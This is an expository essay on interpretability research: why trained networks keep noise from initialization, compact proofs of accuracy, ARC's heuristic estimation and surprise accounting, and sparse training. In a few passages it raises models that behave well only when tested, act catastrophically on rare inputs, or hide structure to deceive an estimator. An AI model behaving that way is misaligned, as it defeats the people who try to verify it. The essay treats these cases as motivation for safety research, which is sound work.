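The researchers recorded their seeds, so an analyst could regenerate the starting weights and apply the earlier tests for leftover initialization, subtracting 0.97 times those weights from each factor and retraining with a different data order. It would be more informative to train networks that keep less of their initialization but reach the same accuracy by the same method, and then apply the same proof strategies. If the guarantee rose substantially from 0.316, leftover initialization would be a cause of the looseness. If it stayed the same, the cause would have to be batch noise or structure that the explanation missed.

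Finding the random seed would shorten a description of the weights but not the proof, because a checker would still have to generate the random matrix and multiply it by the others. The obstacle is the computation needed to rule out harmful combinations, which the number of bits of noise doesn't measure.

### Failed proofs that revealed missing structure

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that combine permutations. The network takes two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and predicts the result of applying one after the other.

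The proof builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is symmetric, so a single run covers all 14,400 inputs. The proof then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealized ones. It counts the real network's answer to an input as correct if the correct answer's lead in the idealized network is larger than that bound.

The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. These networks also deviate from the idealized version, but the deviations are too small to matter, because noise doesn't weaken a proof as long as its worst-case effect is smaller than the correct answer's lead over the other answers.

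The guarantee was zero for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these failures and found that the explanation did not fit many of the networks. In some, a direction that should have been the same across a group of neurons varied between them. Others lacked some of the neurons that the explanation required. For the 55 percent of networks without either problem, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. Much of what might have been dismissed as noise was therefore structure that the explanation described incorrectly.

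An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of zero in all 100 cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite the conflict between earlier accounts of these networks as a reason to set explicit criteria for choosing between explanations, and consider compact proofs a promising way to do this. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of zero may only mean that someone turned a partly correct explanation into a proof too pessimistically.

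### Errors that cancel, and errors that grow with depth

In modular addition, the unexplained errors come from the chance positions of the neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 59. They found that its 512 neurons approximate an integral, like estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and an angle in the neuron's weights sets the rectangle's position.

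The approximation is good, with an actual error between 3 and 5 percent across the network's four main frequencies. But the best bound Yip and colleagues could compute without running every input was between 48 and 70 percent. The rectangles are crowded in some places and sparse in others, and neighboring errors partly cancel. The researchers know about the cancellation but have no efficient way to measure it, so their bound adds up the errors as if none canceled.

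The angles may well be left over from initialization. For one frequency, the gaps between neighboring angles have a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049. Points scattered independently around a circle would have gaps with a standard deviation almost equal to their mean, so these angles are close to random. This spacing could result if training left random starting angles in place, or if it moved them to arbitrary positions. The network also uses the angles, so an analyst can't delete them as noise.

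Deeper networks have the additional problem that each layer can amplify the errors of the one before. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) works out a compact proof based on a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of many layers with one shared list of features. If a layer can stretch differences by at most a factor K, the error bound follows the rule

new bound = K × previous bound + error added at this layer

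With K = 2 and an added error of 0.1 per layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 3.1 after five and 102 after ten. The real error might stay near 0.1 if later layers shrank it, but the rule can't account for that.

For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, this method gives useful bounds within some layers but none for the whole model. One large error term comes from several learned features acting on the same neuron, not from randomness. The proof tracks only the strongest feature and uses worst-case bounds for the others. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for 30 percent of the total input to a neuron on average. Penalizing the other features during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activity. The language model itself didn't change, so this part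 of the looseness came from the analyst's description of it.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a way to tell a loose bound from a real error. They study simplified networks used as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model, and calculate bounds on how far a stand-in can be from the original when someone rewords the input. A verification program gives an upper bound on the worst case, and a search for bad inputs gives a lower bound, because any error the search finds is real.

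In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so pessimistic verification doesn't fully explain the growing error. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's bound as part of its loss reduced the upper bound by about 90 percent. The verifiers can't yet handle a full model, so Ladner and Althoff test each layer separately, and their bounds don't include errors that accumulate across layers.

### Adding noise to limit hidden structure

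None of these proofs can show that an unexplained component is structureless. One proposed remedy is to add random noise to every neuron, or to the values that pass between layers, during training and whenever the network runs. Any mechanism the network relies on must then be strong enough to work despite the noise. Weight decay or a penalty on large values has to stop the network from making its signals larger to compensate. An analyst then has good reason to treat an unexplained signal well below the noise level as structureless.

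The injected noise would also be easier to handle in a proof because its values are independent draws. If the 1,000 errors in the earlier example were injected noise, the figure of 1 in 10^54 would be provable for the network. But the errors from the weights would be fixed numbers with no guarantee of independence, and a proof would still have to bound them.

Noise also changes what the network can compute. The effect of a signal near the noise level isn't proportional to its size, and the network could learn to use this as an extra nonlinear step. Rounding the weights to a few bits during training would similarly limit hidden structure, but it would probably be harder to analyze because it restricts the information in each weight rather than along each path through the network.

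The main weakness is that a network can spread a signal over many neurons. Suppose 10,000 neurons carry the same signal, each at a tenth the size of the noise. A single neuron reveals almost nothing, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise by a factor of 100, leaving the signal ten times as large as the noise. An analyst who checked the neurons one at a time would dismiss a signal that the next layer could easily recover, so any limit on hidden structure has to cover combinations of neurons too.

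## Estimating behavior by treating the unexplained part as random

An analyst can rule out the harmful combinations that loosen a proof only by proving that the network's unexplained parts have no structure, which is usually infeasible. ARC proposes replacing the guarantee with a best estimate that treats the unexplained parts as random and unrelated until someone finds a pattern in them.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

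ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* makes the argument with the digits of π. They look random, so the obvious estimate is that a tenth of them are zeros. When ARC made this argument in 2024, mathematicians considered a proof out of reach. The outputs of some cryptographic hash functions also look random, although nobody can prove that they lack a pattern.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu called this default the presumption of independence in a 2022 paper. For example, suppose x, y and z are independent and each true half the time, and we want to know how often "(x and y) and (y and z)" is true. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both brackets contain y, and we can revise the estimate once we notice this. A valid proof never needs this kind of correction, but we can't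 complete one until we have accounted for every such connection.

In the previous section's example of 1,000 small errors, a proof had to allow for a total of 10, enough to overturn the right answer. An estimator that assumes the errors are independent gives a total of about 0.3, too small to overturn it. If an analyst later finds that the errors share a sign on certain inputs, they can revise the estimate for those inputs.

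ARC tried this on the network Gross and colleagues had used for their proofs, a small one that picks the largest of four numbers. ARC approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven lower bounds were.

### Surprise accounting

An estimate that changes whenever someone finds a pattern raises the question of when to stop looking. ARC's answer is surprise accounting, which adds up two quantities in bits:

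total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

The first term counts the details of the explanation that could have been different. The second is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed behavior.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit combines the same eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some connections, and a final gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

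| What the analyst has noticed | Explanation | Behavior given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

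With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin flip and takes one bit to describe. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing the OR gate reduces this to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits per output.

The NOT gates take 15 bits to describe because there are 15 pairs of matching connections. The two halves differ at the eight connections nearest the inputs and agree at the other seven, so corresponding signals start out as opposites. A pair of gates preserves this opposition if one is an AND and the other an OR, and largely destroys it if they are the same. If the gates were random, the correlation would halve at each layer, from −1 to −0.125 at the final gate. This negative correlation raises the chance of TRUE from 75 to 78.1 percent, which saves 15.08 bits, slightly more than the 15 needed to describe the NOT gates.

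The last observation, that the gates in all seven pairs are swapped, takes seven bits to describe. Together with the NOT pattern, it means that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, and an OR of two opposites is always TRUE. An analyst who had discarded the NOT pattern as noise because it looks like a coincidence on its own would have missed this explanation.

ARC built the circuit, so it knows that 23 bits is probably the minimum. ARC chose one half of the circuit at random, made the other half its exact opposite, and joined them with an OR, which fixed 23 binary choices. When the total surprise equals the amount of selection that produced a behavior, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. In a trained network, most of the selection comes from training, so ARC expects to need to build the explanation alongside the network.

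By the same standard, a list of memorized facts is an adequate explanation if no shorter description predicts the network's answers equally well.

### Competing with random sampling

In ARC's *AlgZoo*, surprise accounting is one of two ways to judge an estimate. The other compares its error with that of random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. With N samples, the average squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this comparison into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that can handle any setting of the weights if it receives suitable advice. The advice can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights themselves. For every N, the estimator must then meet three conditions:

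- It takes no more computing time than N runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- Its average squared error is no larger than that of N random samples.
- It is mechanistic, so it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

Advice that just contained the answer would satisfy a naive version of this principle. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over random contexts. There are far too many contexts for the advice to contain an answer for each.

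ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose there is reason to expect a network's average output to be 0, but running it on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs gives 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because it has no information connecting those 100 inputs to the rest. If the network does always output 1, there should be a reason, and the advice should contain it.

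Another of ARC's examples shows what happens to noise under this principle. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, though it seems as if it should do so on half. Only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The advice should include the fact that only these ten bits matter, which is structure, but not the 49 percent, which is an accident. The estimator can find the 49 percent by running all 1,024 combinations. If it can run only 512, it assumes that half of the rest give 1, which is still slightly more accurate than sampling.

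Noise therefore increases the computing time but not the length of the explanation. The explanation may still be long, because the advice can be as long as the network's weights and just as unreadable to a person.

Knowing the structure helps most with rare events. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^−18. Measuring each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing the failure itself would take around 10^18.

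### Cumulant propagation

A randomly initialized network is the natural first test, because it has no learned structure and should need no advice. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents an estimator that calculates a particular random network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.) The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the weights follow the 2/n rule.

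The method, cumulant propagation, describes the values in each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The procedure is:

1. Choose the highest order to track, K, and write down the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has variance 1, and everything else is zero.
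2. At each weight matrix, combine the cumulants of the incoming values to get those of the weighted sums. This step adds no new error.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a short polynomial that fits it well for roughly normal values. Use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants of the outputs up to order K.
4. Continue to the last layer and report the first-order cumulants.

The matrix from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), shows where the error comes from. Its two outputs are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 4. When a ReLU is applied to a normal value with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the result has a mean of 0.399σ, so the means become 1.197 and 1.596. If the next unit subtracts the first value from the second, the result has a mean of 0.399 and a standard deviation of 2.92, and the calculation is exact up to this point.

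An estimator with K = 2 treats this difference as normal to approximate its average after another ReLU. It gets 1.375, which is 15 percent above the true average of 1.197. The estimate is too high because the difference between two ReLU outputs is lopsided, and only higher-order cumulants describe that. In a layer with hundreds of units, each sum has hundreds of terms and is much closer to normal, so the error is far smaller.

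Wu and colleagues found that the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width. With K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by eight. Getting this rate required calculating some cumulants more accurately. The covariance between two different units shrinks as the network gets wider, so a rough approximation does little harm, but a unit's variance doesn't shrink and needs a correction. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

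Higher orders also require much larger tables. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries, and a fourth-order table has more than 4 billion. The best version of the algorithm stores these tables in a factorized form, which speeds up the calculation by a factor of the width.

For an average squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the factorized algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for networks of a fixed depth as the width grows, with a target error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². The proof uses polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, although they expect it to extend to other functions. The guarantee holds only on average over random weights, so the method could fail on an unlucky or deliberately chosen network.

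They tested ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages:

| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling at equal cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Better at low orders, worse than sampling at K = 4 |

With four hidden layers, some estimates matched the accuracy of sampling using less than a hundredth of the operations. But these counts exclude some redundant work that optimized code could avoid, and the current code often runs slower than sampling.

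The advantage was even larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the network's last step so that its average output was the probability of an unusually large value. An estimate from about 5,700 samples is useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,700. With a similar amount of computation, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller with a relative error below 30 percent.

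Random starting weights have as little pattern as weights can have, at least to an analyst without the seed. The estimator doesn't need an explanation of their values, so initialization noise is not in itself an obstacle to estimation. A proof about the same network would still have to bound the noise's worst-case effect.

### Random networks with many layers

Deep networks are harder, even before training. To find better methods, ARC set up a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants could use any method to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed compute limit. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

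The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of width 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entrant's survey of the published methods, helps explain why. At this depth, an estimator that tracked only averages, variances and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Adding third-order cumulants didn't fix this. The reported gain from the organizers' third-order version fell from a factor of 46 at a depth of 4 to 1.3 at a depth of 32, where it also became unstable. An error in the estimated average of one layer passes to the next at about full strength, so small errors add up over 32 layers. The leading entrants published nothing about their methods, so the survey can't rule out that someone found a way around this.

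Mechanistic estimates were still useful when combined with sampling. One team calculated the average values in the sixth layer mechanistically and compared them with the values in its samples. Correcting for the difference reduced the error of the final estimate by a factor of 2.39.

For the second phase, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of width 1,024, to give cumulant methods a better chance. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026. One entry from August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined covariance propagation, weighted at 75 percent, with sampling, weighted at 25 percent. Its error on 100 public test networks was 25 percent below its baseline.

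So far, there is a strong case that initialization noise is harmless in wide, shallow networks. But no published mechanistic method has matched the best sampling methods on narrower networks with dozens of layers.

### What advice about a trained network could look like

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the most important departures from a normal distribution are of low order. Training can make particular high-order departures large. If a unit responds only when five specific features appear together, for example, an estimator that stops at third order would miss this relationship. Tracking every fifth-order cumulant is impractical because a layer of width 256 has about a trillion of them, so the advice would have to specify the few that matter.

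ARC has come closest with a network that has one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the second layer's. The advice summarizes the trained function in a set of tables, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn alongside the network. Computing an estimate from these tables requires summing a long series of terms. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force for an extremely wide hidden layer, but had no efficient method for more moderate widths.

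In a more general proposal, the advice describes a structured distribution from which the trained weights could be a typical random draw. This is similar to sophistication, but uses a distribution instead of a set. For the 4096-by-4096 matrix with a rank-8 update, the distribution would be "these eight patterns plus independent Gaussian entries". The estimator could calculate the effect of the patterns directly and treat the rest as it would a random network.

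In their rainbow experiments, Guth and colleagues redrew a wide image classifier's weights from a learned distribution, and the network kept most of its accuracy. This gives some support to treating the unexplained part as random, but nobody used the distribution to predict the network's accuracy without running it.

ARC doubts that the proposal works as stated, because a network could use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the network's first few layers apply such a function to some of its own weights, and later layers use the results as if they were weights. Those results could have a simple pattern even though the weights that produced them look completely random. A description of the weights would not include that pattern, so the advice would have to describe the results instead.

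### Building the advice during training

The matching sampling principle is only a claim that good advice exists. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain", which also requires an algorithm for finding the advice. A training algorithm takes a random seed and produces the weights. The seed fixes the initialization and the random choice of data at each step. An explaining algorithm takes the same seed and produces the advice, in at most a constant multiple of the time that training takes. The estimator must match sampling on average over random seeds.

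With the seed, the explaining algorithm can follow the whole training run and update the advice after each step. It can also use information that leaves no visible trace in the final weights. Suppose the training algorithm generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's output is high by luck, and no pattern in its weights explains it. But the explaining algorithm has access to the selection step, so its advice can include that the average output is likely to be unusually high. The estimator has to use this advice without being able to check it.

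ARC's main reason for watching training comes from cryptography. Indistinguishability obfuscation, mentioned in the first section, scrambles a program to hide everything about it except what it does. If something scrambled a network's weights this way, an estimator that presumed independence would miss their structure, and nobody could point out the mistake. ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training creates it.

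The argument shows that no method can work on every possible set of finished weights, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training hides structure this well. The methods in earlier sections often found learned patterns in finished weights. Obfuscation matters mainly if the estimator has to be reliable even on a network that may have been selected to deceive it. In that case, published weights alone wouldn't be enough, and the developer would have to build the advice during training. If this took as long as training, it would double the total time, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

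### Objections and replies

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, later wrote a series of essays on why the plan may fail. One objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that some facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", have no explanation inside the network. If an estimator is allowed to accept such facts unexplained, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it", which is what ARC wants to examine.

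ARC's 2025 position left room for this problem because it allowed some facts about the computation, such as the value of a queen in chess, to go unexplained. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that only facts about the outside data may now go unexplained, and the estimator must use them to derive everything the network computes. It should predict how much losing a queen lowers a model's chance of winning more accurately than playing a comparable number of games would. This makes the goal clearer but harder to reach, and ARC still has to work out how to separate facts about the data from the network's own computation.

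Matolcsi also worried that the search for explanations would waste effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the model never uses. The 2026 reply is that ARC no longer plans to choose which facts deserve an explanation. A network with a trillion weights would get a single piece of advice, about as large as the network, for its learned structure, and extra computing time would handle the rest. A very specific question might need extra advice about as long as the question itself. This would solve the problem if the estimator existed, but so far ARC has built versions only for special cases such as random networks.

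*Low Probability Estimation*, another essay in the series, objects to the presumption of independence itself. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 of every trillion prompts. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others, which could make the real figure thousands of times higher. This correlation comes from how people write prompts, so analyzing the network's weights might never reveal it.

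ARC's answer was that an estimator needs only as much information about such correlations as the model contains. Matolcsi tried for a year to understand what this meant and still couldn't explain it. The essay also points out that ARC's early methods for rare events did worse than importance sampling, an existing technique that samples more of the inputs likely to cause the event. The results on random networks clearly improve on those methods. But the inputs in that work were independent random numbers with a known distribution, so the problem of correlations in real data didn't arise.

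Matolcsi also doubts that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation, an assumption that ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director defends the principle by arguing that, in the history of mathematics and physics, people have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a computation. This is reasonable evidence, but researchers tend to work on phenomena they have some hope of explaining, and the behavior of a large neural network may be a less favorable case.

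The explanations may be too hard to find even if they exist. The director thinks good explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is probably much harder than training the network. The essay gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

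## Training networks that keep less noise

Developers can also reduce the noise by starting with smaller weights, shrinking the weights more strongly during training, or allowing fewer of them to be nonzero. Each of these changes usually also affects what the network learns.

### A smaller starting scale

Halving the starting weights halves what remains of them after training, so weaker learned patterns stand out from the bulk. It doesn't reduce batch noise or memorized detail.

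The main drawback is the weaker signal described in the first section. At half the scale of the 2/n rule, ten layers shrink it about a thousandfold. Many modern networks avoid this with normalization steps that rescale the signal between layers.

A smaller start can also lead to a different solution. Suppose a network with two weights outputs a² + 2b² and has a target of 2. Gradient descent with very small steps ends at these values:

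| Starting value of both weights | Final a | Final b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

When the initial weights are large, the trained network uses both of them. When they are small, b grows much faster than a and accounts for almost all of the output. This second network is easier to describe, but removing noise from the first wouldn't produce it. It also takes longer to train, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight and so is tiny at first.

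The starting scale of the weights matters most when nothing else erases their starting values. In experiments by Das and colleagues, a well-tuned training recipe with weight decay removed the scale's effect on accuracy.

### Stronger or longer weight decay

Weight decay shrinks leftover initialization exponentially. If a training run would leave 5 percent of the starting values, four times as much decay would leave 0.0006 percent. Training four times as long at the same learning rate has the same effect but takes four times the compute.

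Batch noise persists more because every update adds more of it. Its typical size is proportional to 1/√decay (see the formula in the displacement section), so quadrupling the decay only halves it.

Strong decay also shrinks the weights the network needs. In the first section's example, where a + b should equal 3, a decay setting of 0.1 holds the sum at 2.93, and a setting of 1 holds it at 2.4.

Stronger decay would also suit the test suggested earlier for the networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Raising the decay from 0.01 to 1 would shrink the networks' starting values to 5 percent of their original size over the same 3,000 steps, instead of 97 percent.

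### The cleanup phase

Weight decay can also remove things that the network has learned. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of all possible pairs. The general solution represents numbers as waves of a few key frequencies, so the researchers could track it separately from memorization by measuring the loss with only those frequencies kept, and again with only those removed.

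Training went through three phases:

1. For about 1,400 steps, the network memorized its training examples.
2. Until about step 9,400, the general solution formed alongside the memorized one. The network relied on it more and more, but still did badly on new examples.
3. Until about step 14,000, weight decay removed the memorizing components. The total size of the weights fell sharply, and so did the test loss.

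The third phase, called cleanup, removed components the network had learned, not leftover initialization. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, less than 0.01 percent of the starting values remained when cleanup began. The network no longer needed the removed components once the general solution could do the same job with smaller weights. Training this way took roughly ten times as many steps as memorization alone.

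*A theoretical framework for grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2026) gives a general account of this behavior. When decay is very weak, training first fits the data almost as if there were no decay. The weights then slowly shrink, moving through settings that fit the data equally well. In the a + b example, the weights first reach (2, 1) and then drift to (1.5, 1.5). Cleanup therefore requires a path of equally good solutions that leads to smaller weights. A language model may have no way to fit its memorized facts equally well with smaller weights, in which case decay can't remove them without raising the loss.

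### Regularization combined with random-matrix pruning

Before the 2026 pruning study described earlier, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, and regularization, tried to prove that training with a penalty on large weights removes noise. They assume that a weight matrix of width N splits into two parts:

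W = R + S

R is random, with independent normal entries of variance at most 1/N. S is the learned signal, made up of a fixed number of patterns, each strong enough to produce an outlier. The training loss includes a penalty of μ times the sum of all squared weights.

They proved that if training converges to a local minimum of this loss, the Frobenius norm of R goes to zero, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. This follows from the difference between the two norms. In the 4096-by-4096 example, the squared entries of R add up to about 4,096, so removing R lowers the penalty by about 4,096μ. But removing R hardly changes the network's predictions, because R spreads any fixed input thinly over thousands of outputs. Shrinking R would therefore lower the loss, so weights that still contain R can't be at a minimum. Without the penalty this argument fails, and R can stay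 indefinitely.

The proof depends on R being independent of the rest of the network. Earlier experiments showed that other layers can adapt to particular random values, and the theorem doesn't cover such cases. Real training also usually stops before reaching an exact minimum, and batch noise keeps moving the weights.

For their pruning experiments, Berlyand and colleagues used vision transformers that other researchers had already trained. In each of 19 rounds, they removed small weights, taking more at first from layers whose spectra looked random. They then shrank the remaining weights with a penalty that used no training data. The table gives the change in accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points:

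| Network | Original accuracy | Weights removed | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 85.1% | about 30% | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| ViT-Large | 85.85% | 30% | −0.8 | 0 |
| ViT-Large | 85.85% | 50% | not given | −1.4 |

Under the assumed split, small singular values should be mostly noise, but when the researchers deleted them, performance dropped so much that they left this step out. The split therefore describes these networks poorly, even though it led to a useful pruning method.

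### Forcing most weights to be zero

A stricter approach allows only a small fraction of the weights to be nonzero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every update, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the allowed fraction during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models.

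Training a network so that most of its weights are zero removes leftover initialization and batch noise from those weights, but not from the nonzero ones. It also shortens the network's description. If 1 in 1,000 entries of a 4096-by-4096 matrix are nonzero, listing their positions takes about 24 kB and their values about 34 kB, compared with 33.6 MB for the full matrix. Sparse weights could also help with proofs that bound worst-case error. If a unit adds 4,096 errors of equal size and random sign, the worst-case sum is 64 times the typical sum. With four errors, about the number per unit in this example, it is only twice the typical sum.

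To measure how much easier the models were to explain, Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it when every other unit was held at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models, which had no sparsity limit, with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded its type, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the string.

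At a fixed total size, sparser weights led to smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

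In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on children's stories and again found smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the method for finding circuits can also produce one for a task the model had no reason to learn. When Drori searched for a circuit that outputs "is" after male names and "when" after female names, about 30 units were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

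Some circuits also failed where the full model succeeded. On a task with two names, many circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender, while the model gave it 81 percent on average. Drori attributes these failures to the method used to find circuits, not to sparse training. The 16-fold figure is therefore uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter search.

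In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights rather than circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and checked the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model and 9.6 percent in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5 percent in Drori's dense model and 0.4 percent in a small Pythia model.

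This difference is clear, but it is partly because few single weights in the dense models had a large effect, which makes a rule harder to find. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models also remained unexplained, although the rules could refer only to nearby words and would have missed more complex roles.

### Less noise or a different solution?

Most of the gain from sparse training probably comes from training toward a different solution, rather than from removing noise from a dense one. OpenAI's sparsest models work with 99.9 percent of their weights at zero, but a vision transformer lost some accuracy when only half its weights were removed. If a dense model were a sparse network plus noise, deleting the noise should reveal the sparse network without that loss.

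In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) got a similar benefit without restricting the weights. They trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active at a time. Another language model described when each neuron was active, then used that description to classify new examples. It was right 86.6 percent of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7 percent for one with the same width. Chance is 50 percent. When they trained a narrower dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons.

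This kind of crowding can also create connections that look like noise. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) rewrites a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights as 331 million direct connections between tokens, learned features and outputs. One of the strongest connections from the token "IN" raised the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Such connections arise because the model squeezes many features through a narrow internal space, so starting with smaller weights would not prevent them.

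Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. Much of the apparent noise in this larger description can therefore be removed. But about 99 million connections remained, 34 times the number of weights in the original model.

Ordinary models contain some sparse structure. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated the weight matrices of trained models as products of two sparse matrices. In GPT-2 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models, this gave circuits with fewer connections than those from the methods they compared it with, without training a new model. Splitting the matrices exactly into two dense ones did not give the same benefit. A dense model can therefore have a simpler description that its original weights obscure, even when those weights are not noise.

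Sparse and dense models may also use similar methods. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the preceding text. They correctly predicted that very long lists would cause errors, and such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the fact that both kinds of model predict the same words poorly, which could be true of any two competent models.

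### The smallest weights that compute a function

A theorem from 2026 links small weights to short descriptions. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, with as much memory as they need. Their weights have fixed precision, so each weight is a whole multiple of some smallest step δ. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the theorem is:

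smallest possible sum of squared weights ÷ δ² ≈ K(f) ÷ log₂ K(f)

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The proof has two halves:

- Every nonzero weight adds at least δ² to the sum, so a network with a small sum has few nonzero weights. Listing their positions and values gives a short program that runs the network.
- Conversely, the positions of the nonzero weights in a large, mostly empty matrix can store any program. A small additional circuit reads the program and runs it.

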